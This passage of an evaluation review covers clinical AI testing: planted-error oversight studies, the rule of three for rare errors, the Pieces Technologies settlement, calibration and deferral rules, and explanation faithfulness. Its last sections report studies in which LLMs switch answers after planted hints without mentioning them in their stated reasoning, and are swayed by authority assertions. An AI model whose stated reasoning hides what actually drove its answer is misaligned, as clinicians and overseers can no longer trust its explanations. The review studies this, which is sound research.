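The loss is not inevitable either. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, and those without one 32.4%. In a case of a rare blood vessel inflammation, 85% of the students with the LLM got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students had a lot of room to improve, and they needed to take only one diagnosis from the LLM, whereas a management plan can have a dozen parts. The 50 physicians in the 2024 trial described earlier had less room to improve on diagnosis and hardly did.

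So the same model with the same score might help a student a great deal, a generalist somewhat and a patient at home not at all. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) cites similar differences among professionals, whose acceptance of decision support varies with role, specialty and how well the tool fits their existing work. A maker can measure how much a model helps directly by testing it with the kind of user named in the intended use and grading the user's final decision instead of the model's answer.

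### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A tool helps less when physicians ignore its good advice, and it can harm patients when they follow its bad advice. The usual assurance against such harm is that a clinician checks every output. Experiments described earlier give mixed results on how well this works. Misleading advice cut medical students' accuracy by more than half, whereas intensive care doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses in a simulation. These results may not hold for other tools.

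*CardioBench* (2026), a heart-disease benchmark, recommends that studies of real use measure how many errors people catch and how strongly they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions. An evaluator can do this by planting known errors and counting how many clinicians catch.

Suppose an evaluator is testing a tool that drafts medication lists for patients leaving hospital. The evaluator prepares 200 drafts, plants one dangerous error in each of 50, and shuffles all 200. Doctors like those who will use the tool then review the drafts in their usual software, with their usual time limits. The results below are invented.

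| Planted error | Number planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A dose ten times too high | 20 | 19 |
| A drug to which the patient is allergic | 15 | 13 |
| A missing blood thinner | 15 | 6 |
| All | 50 | 38 |

The doctors caught 76% of the planted errors overall (95% interval about 63% to 86%), but only 40% of the omissions. A reviewer can see a wrong dose on the page but has to think of a missing drug unprompted. An evaluator who planted only wrong doses would have reported a catch rate of 95%. Planted errors should therefore resemble the tool's real errors in kind and in how obvious they are.

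The catch rate also has to be combined with the tool's own error rate:

errors that reach patients = errors in the drafts × (1 − share caught)

If 2% of drafts omit a blood thinner and doctors catch 40% of those omissions, 1.2% of patients go home without the drug. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often doctors forget it when they write the list themselves. If they forget it for 0.5% of patients, the tool more than doubles the rate of omissions, even though a doctor reviews every draft. A test of oversight therefore needs a comparison group of doctors who work without the tool.

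The 150 correct drafts are needed because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error. The intensive care doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. If 2% of a tool's recommendations were unsafe, then out of 1,000 recommendations those doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. About 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe recommendation does no harm when the doctor's own choice is equally good, but stopping so many removes much of the reason for having the tool.

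Evaluators also plant errors far more often than real ones occur, because otherwise they would need thousands of drafts. Doctors will stay alert if they find a mistake in every fourth draft, but they may not after 300 good drafts in a row. To get closer to normal conditions, a hospital could plant occasional errors in everyday work and have the software reveal each one before the doctor's approval takes effect. The hospital would have to be very sure that the software never failed to do this. If it can't be, it is left with the catch rate from a simulation, which is best read as an upper estimate.

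### The defence of benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful, partly because they are cheap. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $61 running twelve models through 3,076 multiple-choice questions, and anyone can repeat the test the day a new model comes out. An outcome trial can take years and cost millions.

Benchmarks are also more reliable for rejecting systems than for approving them. A model that gives dangerous advice on a complete, clearly written case is unlikely to do better with a confused patient and a missing record. But a benchmark can screen out unsafe models only if its pass mark is high enough. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, including a small one from 2024, scored above the 60% that a human needs to pass the US medical licensing exam.

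Scoring must also reward the right behaviour. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, GPT-4o scored 3% on the 175 questions with the images removed, far below chance, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing was correct, so a simple pass mark would have rejected the most cautious model in the group.

Newer benchmarks address some of the objections by measuring harm. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues built 100 cases from real requests for specialist advice at Stanford. At least three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on how far its benefits outweigh its risks. A model makes a harmful error if it recommends an inappropriate action or omits an appropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all raters agreed.

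Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A benchmark that penalised only wrong statements would have missed most of them. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice. Tools that search the medical literature before answering did better than general models.

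These percentages are not rates of injury, because the grader was strict about actions that an answer implied but did not state, and a real doctor would fill in some of the gaps. The ranking of systems is probably more reliable than the percentages.

*IatroBench* (2026) also scores omissions, from 0 (best) to 4 (worst), and shows how an average can hide large differences between scenarios. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on one scenario about harm reduction, where the other five models scored 1 or 2. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 0 on five of the ten emergency-type scenarios in one group. A buyer should check the scenarios closest to the intended use before the overall score.

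A score that counts harm is closer to what matters, but it still measures only the model's text. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* argues that improving a benchmark cannot settle some of the assumptions that link it to patient care, such as the assumption that a proxy resembles the real outcome. That seems right, because no set of written cases could have shown that Kenyan clinicians would fully follow only a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts.

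### What would settle the matter

The studies so far mostly show that test scores overestimate results in use. But if every system did worse in the clinic by about the same amount, the scores would still identify the best one. The dispute is over whether systems with higher scores lead to better care, and settling it requires benchmark scores and clinical results for the same systems.

Such a study would need a lot of systems, because each one supplies only a single data point. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation is:

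tanh(atanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

where r is the correlation found and n is the number of systems. If researchers found a correlation of 0.8 across five systems, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99, which is compatible with almost anything. With 20 systems it would run from 0.55 to 0.92.

Measuring patient outcomes for 20 systems would be very expensive. If each system had as many patients as the AI Consult group in the Kenyan trial, the study would need about 94,000 patients. Even then, each system would have only about 100 treatment failures. Chance alone could easily move that number by 20 in either direction, so real differences between systems would be hard to detect.

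A more practical study would measure a more common outcome, such as treatment errors, judged by physicians who don't know which system the clinician used. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to one of 20 systems and compare each system's error rate with its scores on a multiple-choice exam, a harm-based benchmark like NOHARM, and a simulation in which clinicians use the system on test cases that include planted errors. They could then run trials that measure patients' health on a few of the systems with the lowest and highest error rates, to check whether fewer errors meant healthier patients.

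If the harm-based benchmark predicted the ranking well, regulators could reasonably accept it for new versions and similar products, and save outcome trials for new kinds of use. If only the simulation predicted it well, they should test clinicians and systems together. If none of the scores predicted the ranking, advocates of trials would be right that each product needs its own trial.

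## Can a very low error rate be shown before deployment?

Even a test that matched real use perfectly could miss an error that occurs once in 100,000 cases if it contained too few cases. Pieces Technologies advertised an error rate that low for software that summarises hospital patients' charts, and the State of Texas disputed the figure.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. According to the later settlement, the company also advertised a severe rate below 1 in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is also 1 in 100,000.

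Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the settlement on 18 September 2024. According to his office's press release, the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

Pieces signed a five-year "assurance of voluntary compliance." The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* sets out the terms. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must define the measure and explain how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the products are for, the known or reasonably knowable risks, and which misuses make errors more likely. According to Healthcare Dive, the company must also submit to compliance monitoring. Pieces was not fined, although the National Law Review notes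 that Texas consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that its figure was accurate. The company objected that the assurance covers only how it reported hallucinations, not the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations.

A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picks summaries at random, and a second AI model compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries. The attorney general's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. Neither the press release nor the company's reply gives the number of summaries checked or the number of severe errors found. An outsider would need both numbers to judge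 the claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of summaries contain a severe error, and reviewers check n summaries that are independent of one another. The chance that one summary is free of severe errors is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

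p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n independent test cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its true error rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a single death. Drug makers use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

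Establishing a bound of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires reviewing about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. Most studies are far smaller. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study in which doctors reported no severe harm in 100 AI-drafted summaries. That result is reassuring but compatible with a rate as high as 3%. Even 10,000 summaries with no severe error would be compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, thirty times the rate Pieces advertised. This arithmetic shows how much evidence any company would need for such a claim, not how many errors Pieces' software makes.

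The requirement grows if reviewers find any errors:

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

A product that meets the claimed error rate will often fail its first test. If the true rate is 1 severe error in 200,000 summaries, a batch of 300,000 has only a 22% chance of containing none. For an 80% chance, the true rate would need to be about 1 in 1.3 million.

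Testing several candidates and choosing the best one afterwards also takes more cases, because each candidate is another chance to get lucky. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* gives an example with a much less ambitious target. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify error rates of 1% among the severe cases in three clinical test sets, and none had enough such cases. The COVID-19 set had 366. Certifying a single decision policy chosen in advance would have taken 459 without an error, and choosing from the full range of policies would have taken 1,233. (Both figures exceed the 300 that the rule of three gives because the method tests several claims at once.)

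### Errors that reviewers miss

The rule of three assumes that reviewers catch every severe error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a study found no serious harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers catch only a share s of severe errors, the number of clean summaries needed becomes:

n ≈ 3 / (p × s)

For a reviewer or screening model that catches half of them, that is 600,000.

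A method like the one Pieces described is vulnerable to this problem, because a physician who sees only flagged summaries cannot find errors in the rest. The physician does remove false alarms, which matters when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a model's false alarms distort the estimate of a very low rate much more than its misses do. If a model wrongly flagged one summary in 1,000 and the true error rate were 1 in 100,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real error.

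The screening model in *CARE* (2026) flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians had identified as hallucinated. At that rate, a maker would need about 340,000 clean summaries. But a model may be better or worse at catching severe hallucinations than others, so the maker should measure its detection rate for severe ones separately, for example by planting severe errors in test summaries.

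Having people read every summary would be very slow. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. Looking only for severe errors would be quicker, but at five minutes per summary it would still take about 14 years. The clinicians in the study also missed some hallucinations that Mendel's software found.

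### What counts as an error, and out of how many

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the scoring rule or the sampling changes a measured rate without changing the model. For clinical summaries, the measured rate of severe errors depends on how "severe" is defined. Abridge, another company that makes documentation software, calls an unsupported statement "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would most likely have a negative impact, such as on clinical care, if left uncorrected. An invented penicillin allergy might not qualify, because most patients would get another antibiotic that works. It would qualify if the definition included any error that *could* cause serious harm.

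Abridge also allows errors to count as less severe if they are easy to recognise. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it could exclude a lethal dose from the count of severe errors because a doctor would probably notice it. Bednarczyk et al. (2026) avoid this by scoring each failure's frequency, severity and ease of detection separately.

A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions. A summary that omits a blood thinner could be as dangerous as one that invents a drug. Most of the potentially severe errors that the NOHARM benchmark found in AI's clinical advice were omissions. Clinicians can also disagree about which omissions matter. In *CARE*, the score for omissions in one set of short clinic notes was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's, although each set of labels covered only about 15 notes.

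The unit used for the error rate, whether sentence, summary or patient, matters at least as much. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. The table below applies that ratio to 100,000 summaries. Its other inputs are invented, with 20 sentences per summary and one severe error in the summaries of each of ten patients.

| Unit | Calculation | Error rate |
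|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 10 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Summary | 10 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Patient | 10 in 7,200 | 1 in 720 |

A maker could truthfully advertise this product as having fewer than one severe error per 100,000 if it counted sentences. The unit can even change which of two results looks better. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of forms that an AI phone agent filled in during two periods. From the first period to the second, the share of fields that reviewers corrected rose from 0.117% to 0.17%, but the share of calls with at least one corrected field fell from 0.58% to 0.44%.

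The rule of three requires independent summaries, and repeated summaries of one patient are not independent. If the software reads an old note correctly on Monday, it will probably read it correctly on Tuesday, so 14 clean summaries of one patient are weaker evidence than one clean summary for each of 14 patients. With 14 summaries per patient and a similarity (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect described earlier is 2.3, which would raise the requirement from 300,000 summaries to about 690,000. Reviewing one summary per patient avoids this problem but requires many patients. Even 72,000 patients, with one clean summary each, would give a bound of only 1 in 24,000.

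A software update restarts the count, because the new version may make errors the old one didn't. Pieces took seven months to produce its first million summaries. At that pace, 300,000 would take about two months, so a maker that updated its software every month would never collect that many from one version in ordinary use. It could instead run each new version on stored records, but people would still have to check the output.

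### A test with 307,000 calls

Hippocratic AI has come closer to these numbers than most. Its agent, Polaris, phones patients about matters such as follow-up care, medication and appointments, but does not diagnose or prescribe. Before using it with patients, the company ran its own study of Polaris, which Mukherjee and colleagues, who work there, call the largest safety validation study of healthcare AI to date.

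A total of 6,527 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, talked to the agent in 306,965 test calls and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's own nurses reviewed the flags and graded their severity, and physicians decided the difficult cases. Over four versions, the share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%. Advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% in an early version to 0.00% in the last, which the paper describes as "complete elimination of severe harm risk".

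The data do not support a conclusion that strong. The calls were spread over four versions, and the confidence interval for the last version's correct advice (99.53% to 99.63%) implies that it received only about 64,000 of them. By the rule of three, no severe errors in 64,000 calls gives an upper bound on the severe-error rate of about 1 in 21,000. That would be a good result for a phone agent, but it is nearly five times the rate that Pieces advertised for its summaries. If the callers noticed only half of the severe errors, the bound would be about 1 in 11,000. Another table in the paper also gives human clinicians a severe-harm rate of 0.00%, although clinicians do sometimes make severe errors.

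The company's publications also give different severe-harm rates for Polaris 1.0. The rate is 0.06% in Bhimani (2025), *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, and 0.32% in the 2026 paper. A buyer would need to know whether the company had changed the definition, the set of calls or something else.

A simulation with clinicians as callers leaves out much of what makes real calls difficult. Nurses know which symptoms matter and how to pronounce the drugs, while patients may be frightened, hard of hearing or sitting next to a loud television. Mukherjee and colleagues write that many apparent reasoning errors begin with the agent mishearing a drug name or mistaking background speech for the patient's. They give the example of software that hears the Spanish "sí" as the letter C. The mix of calls may also be unrealistic, so the error rate in test calls may differ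 from the rate in patient calls. Because no patient acted on the advice, reviewers had to guess how much harm it would have done.

The test was still useful because it could hardly have missed a severe error rate of 0.33%, which would produce about 200 such errors in 64,000 calls. But the company relies on the results for more than this. Bhimani writes that the framework allows over 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot". Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* now describes Polaris 5.0, a later model than any in the four-version test.

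### Concentrating on high-risk cases

Evaluators can reply that they don't need to read 300,000 routine summaries, because severe errors are concentrated in certain cases. There are more ways to make a dangerous mistake in a summary for a transplant patient on 15 drugs than in one for a healthy person with a broken wrist. Kaur's calculations support this kind of targeted testing. In one illustration, a test procedure produces a harmful output 90% of the time if a system is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. Ordinary prompts produce a harmful output once in 1,000 tries from the unsafe system and once in 2,000 from the safe one. Under these assumptions, a single clean run of the procedure provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts.

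A sample chosen this way finds hazards quickly, but it does not directly give an error rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) illustrates this with translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Language models checked a sample of 3,000 passages that deliberately included many ranked as high-risk. They found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest passages and 6.9% of the whole sample. Neither figure is the error rate for the full collection of 46,479 passages, because risky passages were much more common in the sample. Checking the fifth of the collection ranked riskiest would have caught only an estimated 40% of the major errors.

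To get an overall rate, evaluators have to weight each group by its share of real cases:

overall rate = sum over all groups of (share of cases in the group × error rate in the group)

Here is an invented example for a product that writes a million summaries a year.

| Group | Summaries per year | Reviewed | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

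The raw rate is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, which makes the product look worse than it probably is. High-risk patients make up 1% of summaries and have an error rate of 0.2%, so the weighted rate is 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. The search found one error per 500 high-risk summaries, whereas a random sample would have needed about 50,000 summaries per error.

But the weighted rate is much less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, finding no severe errors in 5,000 summaries for everyone else is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 5,000 in that group, which alone would put the overall rate at about 1 in 1,700. If reviewers had found one severe error among those 5,000, the estimate would have risen from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 4,600. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, the maker would still need roughly 300,000 summaries from that group without a severe error.

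The maker could avoid this only by showing in some other way that the ordinary cases are safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does this for computer programs by proving that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only the rest. If a maker could prove that 99% of its summaries contained no severe error, 3,000 clean reviews from the other 1% would be enough. Such a proof is much harder for free text than for a program, but a maker can rule out some errors by design, for example by having ordinary code, rather than the language model, copy doses and allergies from the record.

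A hospital may not need an error rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Pieces' 2023 announcement mentions studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. If 2% of doctors' summaries and 1% of the software's had a severe error, reviewers could probably detect the difference with about 2,300 summaries of each kind, provided they applied the same definition to both and did not know who had written which. The software's maker could run this comparison before release, and the result would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software than a very low error rate with no human comparison.

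## Are a system's confidence and explanations reliable evidence?

A hospital that knows a product's error rate still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. Many systems give clinicians a confidence score and an explanation to help them judge an answer. Both are claims by the system, and either can be wrong even when the answer is right.

Explanations are more disputed as evidence than confidence is. Jia and colleagues argue that explanations help developers find errors and can support parts of a safety case. But in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called it a "false hope" to expect current explanation methods to make decisions about individual patients transparent or trustworthy. They recommended thorough validation instead.

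### Computed probabilities and written confidence

A model that looks for heart failure on CT scans outputs a number, such as 0.87. Its developers fitted it to patients whose diagnosis they knew, so the number is related to real outcomes, but sometimes only loosely. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* reports AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 for such a model in patients who arrived short of breath, but "suboptimal" agreement between its probabilities and the share of patients who had the condition. A hospital can often fix this by correcting the numbers against its own patients' diagnoses. The researchers tried this by fitting a correction to half of their 232 patients and applying it to the other half.

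An LLM that writes "I am 90% confident" produces those words in the same way as the rest of its answer. The figure reliably reflects how often such answers are right only if training taught the model to match the two, and it may change if the user rewords the question. The probabilities that the model computes for each next word are no substitute, because it can give near-certain probability to the words "the most likely diagnosis is" and then spread its probability over many diagnoses. Phrases like "almost certainly" are even harder to check, because someone first has to decide what percentage they stand for.

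### Calibration error

The same measure works for both kinds of confidence. Evaluators group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between stated confidence and share right)

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is the average of the gaps, 12.5 points.

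Confidence figures can have a low calibration error and still not help a doctor decide which answers to check. This system got 125 of its 200 answers right, or 62.5%. If it had given every answer a confidence of 62.5%, its calibration error would have been zero, but the figures would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators therefore also calculate an AUROC, here the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. This system's AUROC is only 0.58, so its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

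### Stated confidence on medical questions

Griot and colleagues argued in 2025 that LLMs cannot judge their own knowledge well enough for reliable medical reasoning. Their test, MetaMedQA, includes some questions with no correct answer among the choices and others that nobody can answer. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on the 1,373 MetaMedQA questions and asked for a numerical confidence with each answer.

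| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error | 27.6 points | 6.2 points |
| AUROC of confidence for right against wrong answers | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing right choices that the model recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The 2025 conclusion now looks too broad, since GPT-5.5's stated confidence is informative. GPT-4.1 nano is a very small model, though, so the table overstates how much the best models improved. GPT-5.5's average confidence in its wrong answers was still high, and it failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions. The second failure is probably more dangerous in a clinic, where records often lack the fact needed to settle the diagnosis.

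People are not well calibrated either. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared chatbots with people on factual questions that nobody could look up. The people and most of the chatbots were overconfident, and all but one of the chatbots estimated their own performance more accurately than the people did. The questions were not clinical, but the result is a reason to compare a system's calibration with that of the clinicians who would otherwise decide.

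### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Some systems avoid errors by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess instead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original test of 6,000 short factual questions. The firm tells each model to answer only if it is confident, and then calculates:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

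Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' current results on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

The hallucination rate leaves out questions the model gets right, so it isn't the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%, while another answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 10%. Out of 100 questions, the first gives 10 wrong answers and the second gives 6, but the second also leaves up to 54 unanswered, which few clinics would accept. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of general knowledge, found that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions.

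These rates may also differ in patient care. Health is only one of the test's six fields, the answers are things like names and numbers, and the models have no access to search tools or a patient's record. A clinical product built on GPT-6.2 Astra could guess much less often if it searched current guidelines before answering. The results are still a good reason to test a product on questions it should decline, whichever model it uses.

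### Testing a rule for deferring to a clinician

A hospital can use a system's confidence to decide which cases a clinician handles. For example, a deferral rule might let the system handle cases where its confidence is at least 90% and send the rest to clinicians. To test the rule, evaluators run the system on cases with known answers, including those it would hand over, and compare the number of errors avoided with the number of cases handed over. The table gives invented results for 1,000 cases, assuming that the system alone would make errors in 150 of them and that clinicians make errors in 20% of the cases they receive.

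| Hand over if confidence is below | Cases handed over | System errors avoided | System errors left | Clinician errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 90% | 300 | 105 | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| 95% | 600 | 135 | 15 | 120 | 135 |

Handing over the 300 cases with the lowest confidence avoids 105 system errors, compared with about 45 for 300 cases chosen at random, so the confidence figures are informative here. But the benefit shrinks as clinicians take on more cases. The first 100 cases handed over avoid one system error for every two cases, while raising the cut-off from 90% to 95% avoids one for every ten additional cases. Because clinicians make errors too, raising the cut-off to 95% makes care worse overall and doubles their work.

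The 20% assumption is not especially harsh. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, individual physicians who looked for signs of a severe lung condition on chest X-rays were right 81% of the time, and the AI model was right 85% of the time. Clinicians may do worse on the cases a rule sends them if the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people. Evaluators should therefore test clinicians on these cases rather than assume they get them right.

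Errors also differ in cost. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses a score for systems that can decline to answer:

score = (right answers given − wrong answers given) / all cases

By this score, never handing over does better (0.70) than the 90% rule (0.61), because a wrong answer subtracts only as much as a right one adds. If a wrong answer subtracts five times as much, the 90% rule does better, scoring 0.43 against 0.10. A maker that advertises a deferral rule should therefore say how it weighed errors against handovers. A hospital short of clinicians might reasonably choose a different cut-off from one with plenty.

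### Explanations as tools for developers

A clinician can use a system's confidence to decide which answers to check, but not to work out what might be wrong with them. Explanations are supposed to help with that. Jia and colleagues argue for explanations by using several kinds while building a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator.

The team first used explanations to find harmful training data. They trained two versions of the model, one with and one without patients who had needed the breathing tube back within 48 hours of its removal, and picked a patient for whom the two versions made different predictions. They then estimated how much each training case had influenced the wrong prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube back, so the team left that group out of the training data.

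Next, the researchers ranked the model's inputs by influence. Sedation, the oxygen setting and the ventilator's mode ranked highest, while ethnicity, gender and age had little influence, roughly as clinicians would expect. Finally, they looked for small changes to one 78-year-old patient's data that would reverse the model's advice. At least five inputs had to change, so a single faulty sensor would probably not have reversed it.

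This evidence is weak, since two of the three checks involved a close look at only one patient. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a claim of robustness needs many more patients, and conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety alone. The ranking is also an average, so the model could still rely on something irrelevant for a small group of patients.

Explanations can still reveal problems that validation misses. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Inspection showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. As with the shortcuts described earlier, testing on more patients from the same hospital would not expose this one, because priests there did visit the dying. A test at a second hospital might have shown a drop in accuracy, but an explanation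 also shows developers which predictor to remove.

### Heat maps on X-rays

For images, the most common explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that contributed most to the model's output. The usual test is of location. A radiologist draws a box around the abnormality, and evaluators calculate how well the hottest area matches it:

overlap = area inside both / area inside either

If a radiologist's box covers 40 square centimetres, the hot area on the heat map covers 50 and they share 30, then together they cover 60 and the overlap is 30 / 60, or 50%. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* made a similar comparison between heat maps and a radiologist's boxes, but by eye and on selected images. The match was good overall, but two of the three model designs located small nodules fairly poorly.

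A location test compares the heat map with the area the radiologist marked, so it cannot establish that the heat map is faithful, meaning that the highlighted area is what produced the model's output. A better test is to cover the highlighted area and run the model again. If the heat map is faithful, the model's probability should fall much more than when evaluators cover an equally large area elsewhere. Gurram and colleagues found that leading models often still report a lesion after researchers have erased it. In those cases, a heat map centred on the lesion would have been misleading.

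Evaluators also need to check the explanations a model gives when it is wrong. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, found that 95 at least partly matched the expected area and 9 highlighted artefacts. But all 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. If the heat maps for its errors look just as plausible, they won't help anyone catch those errors. Asking users whether they find heat maps useful doesn't test this either. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 20 of 26 participants gave one type of heat map at least three out of five for usefulness, but those ratings don't measure whether it accurately showed what the model relied on.

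### Planting a hint to test written reasoning

LLMs explain themselves in sentences, which are easier to read than heat maps but no easier to verify. The standard test of their faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
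4. Count how often the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

A model's stated reasoning can leave out the probable cause of its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study of models that switched answers after being given a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those figures and extends the test to 12 open models, which mentioned the hint in 40% to 90% of cases. The questions were mostly not medical, and the rates depend on how evaluators count a mention. Young cites an earlier analysis in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

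Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their hint stated that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. Models may treat a direct statement of the answer as an instruction, so these figures probably overstate how easily a stray remark in a patient's record would mislead them.

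The same study also tested faithfulness by having each model list up to five reasons and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the stated reasons often did not drive the answer. That inference is weak because exam cases usually contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a doctor would usually keep the same diagnosis without one of them. The researchers also write that removals helped more often than they harmed, but average accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The helpful removals look frequent because the paper measures them only among questions the model first got wrong, and ChatGPT got only eight wrong.

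### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the hidden reasoning that many models write before answering with the answer users see. They added either a false clinical claim or a bare assertion of the wrong answer to 8,627 medical questions. GPT-5.4, the strongest of their three models, chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. An assertion from an authority raised its rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 for an assertion from a patient. An error in a specialist's letter could therefore mislead such a model far more than something a patient misremembers.

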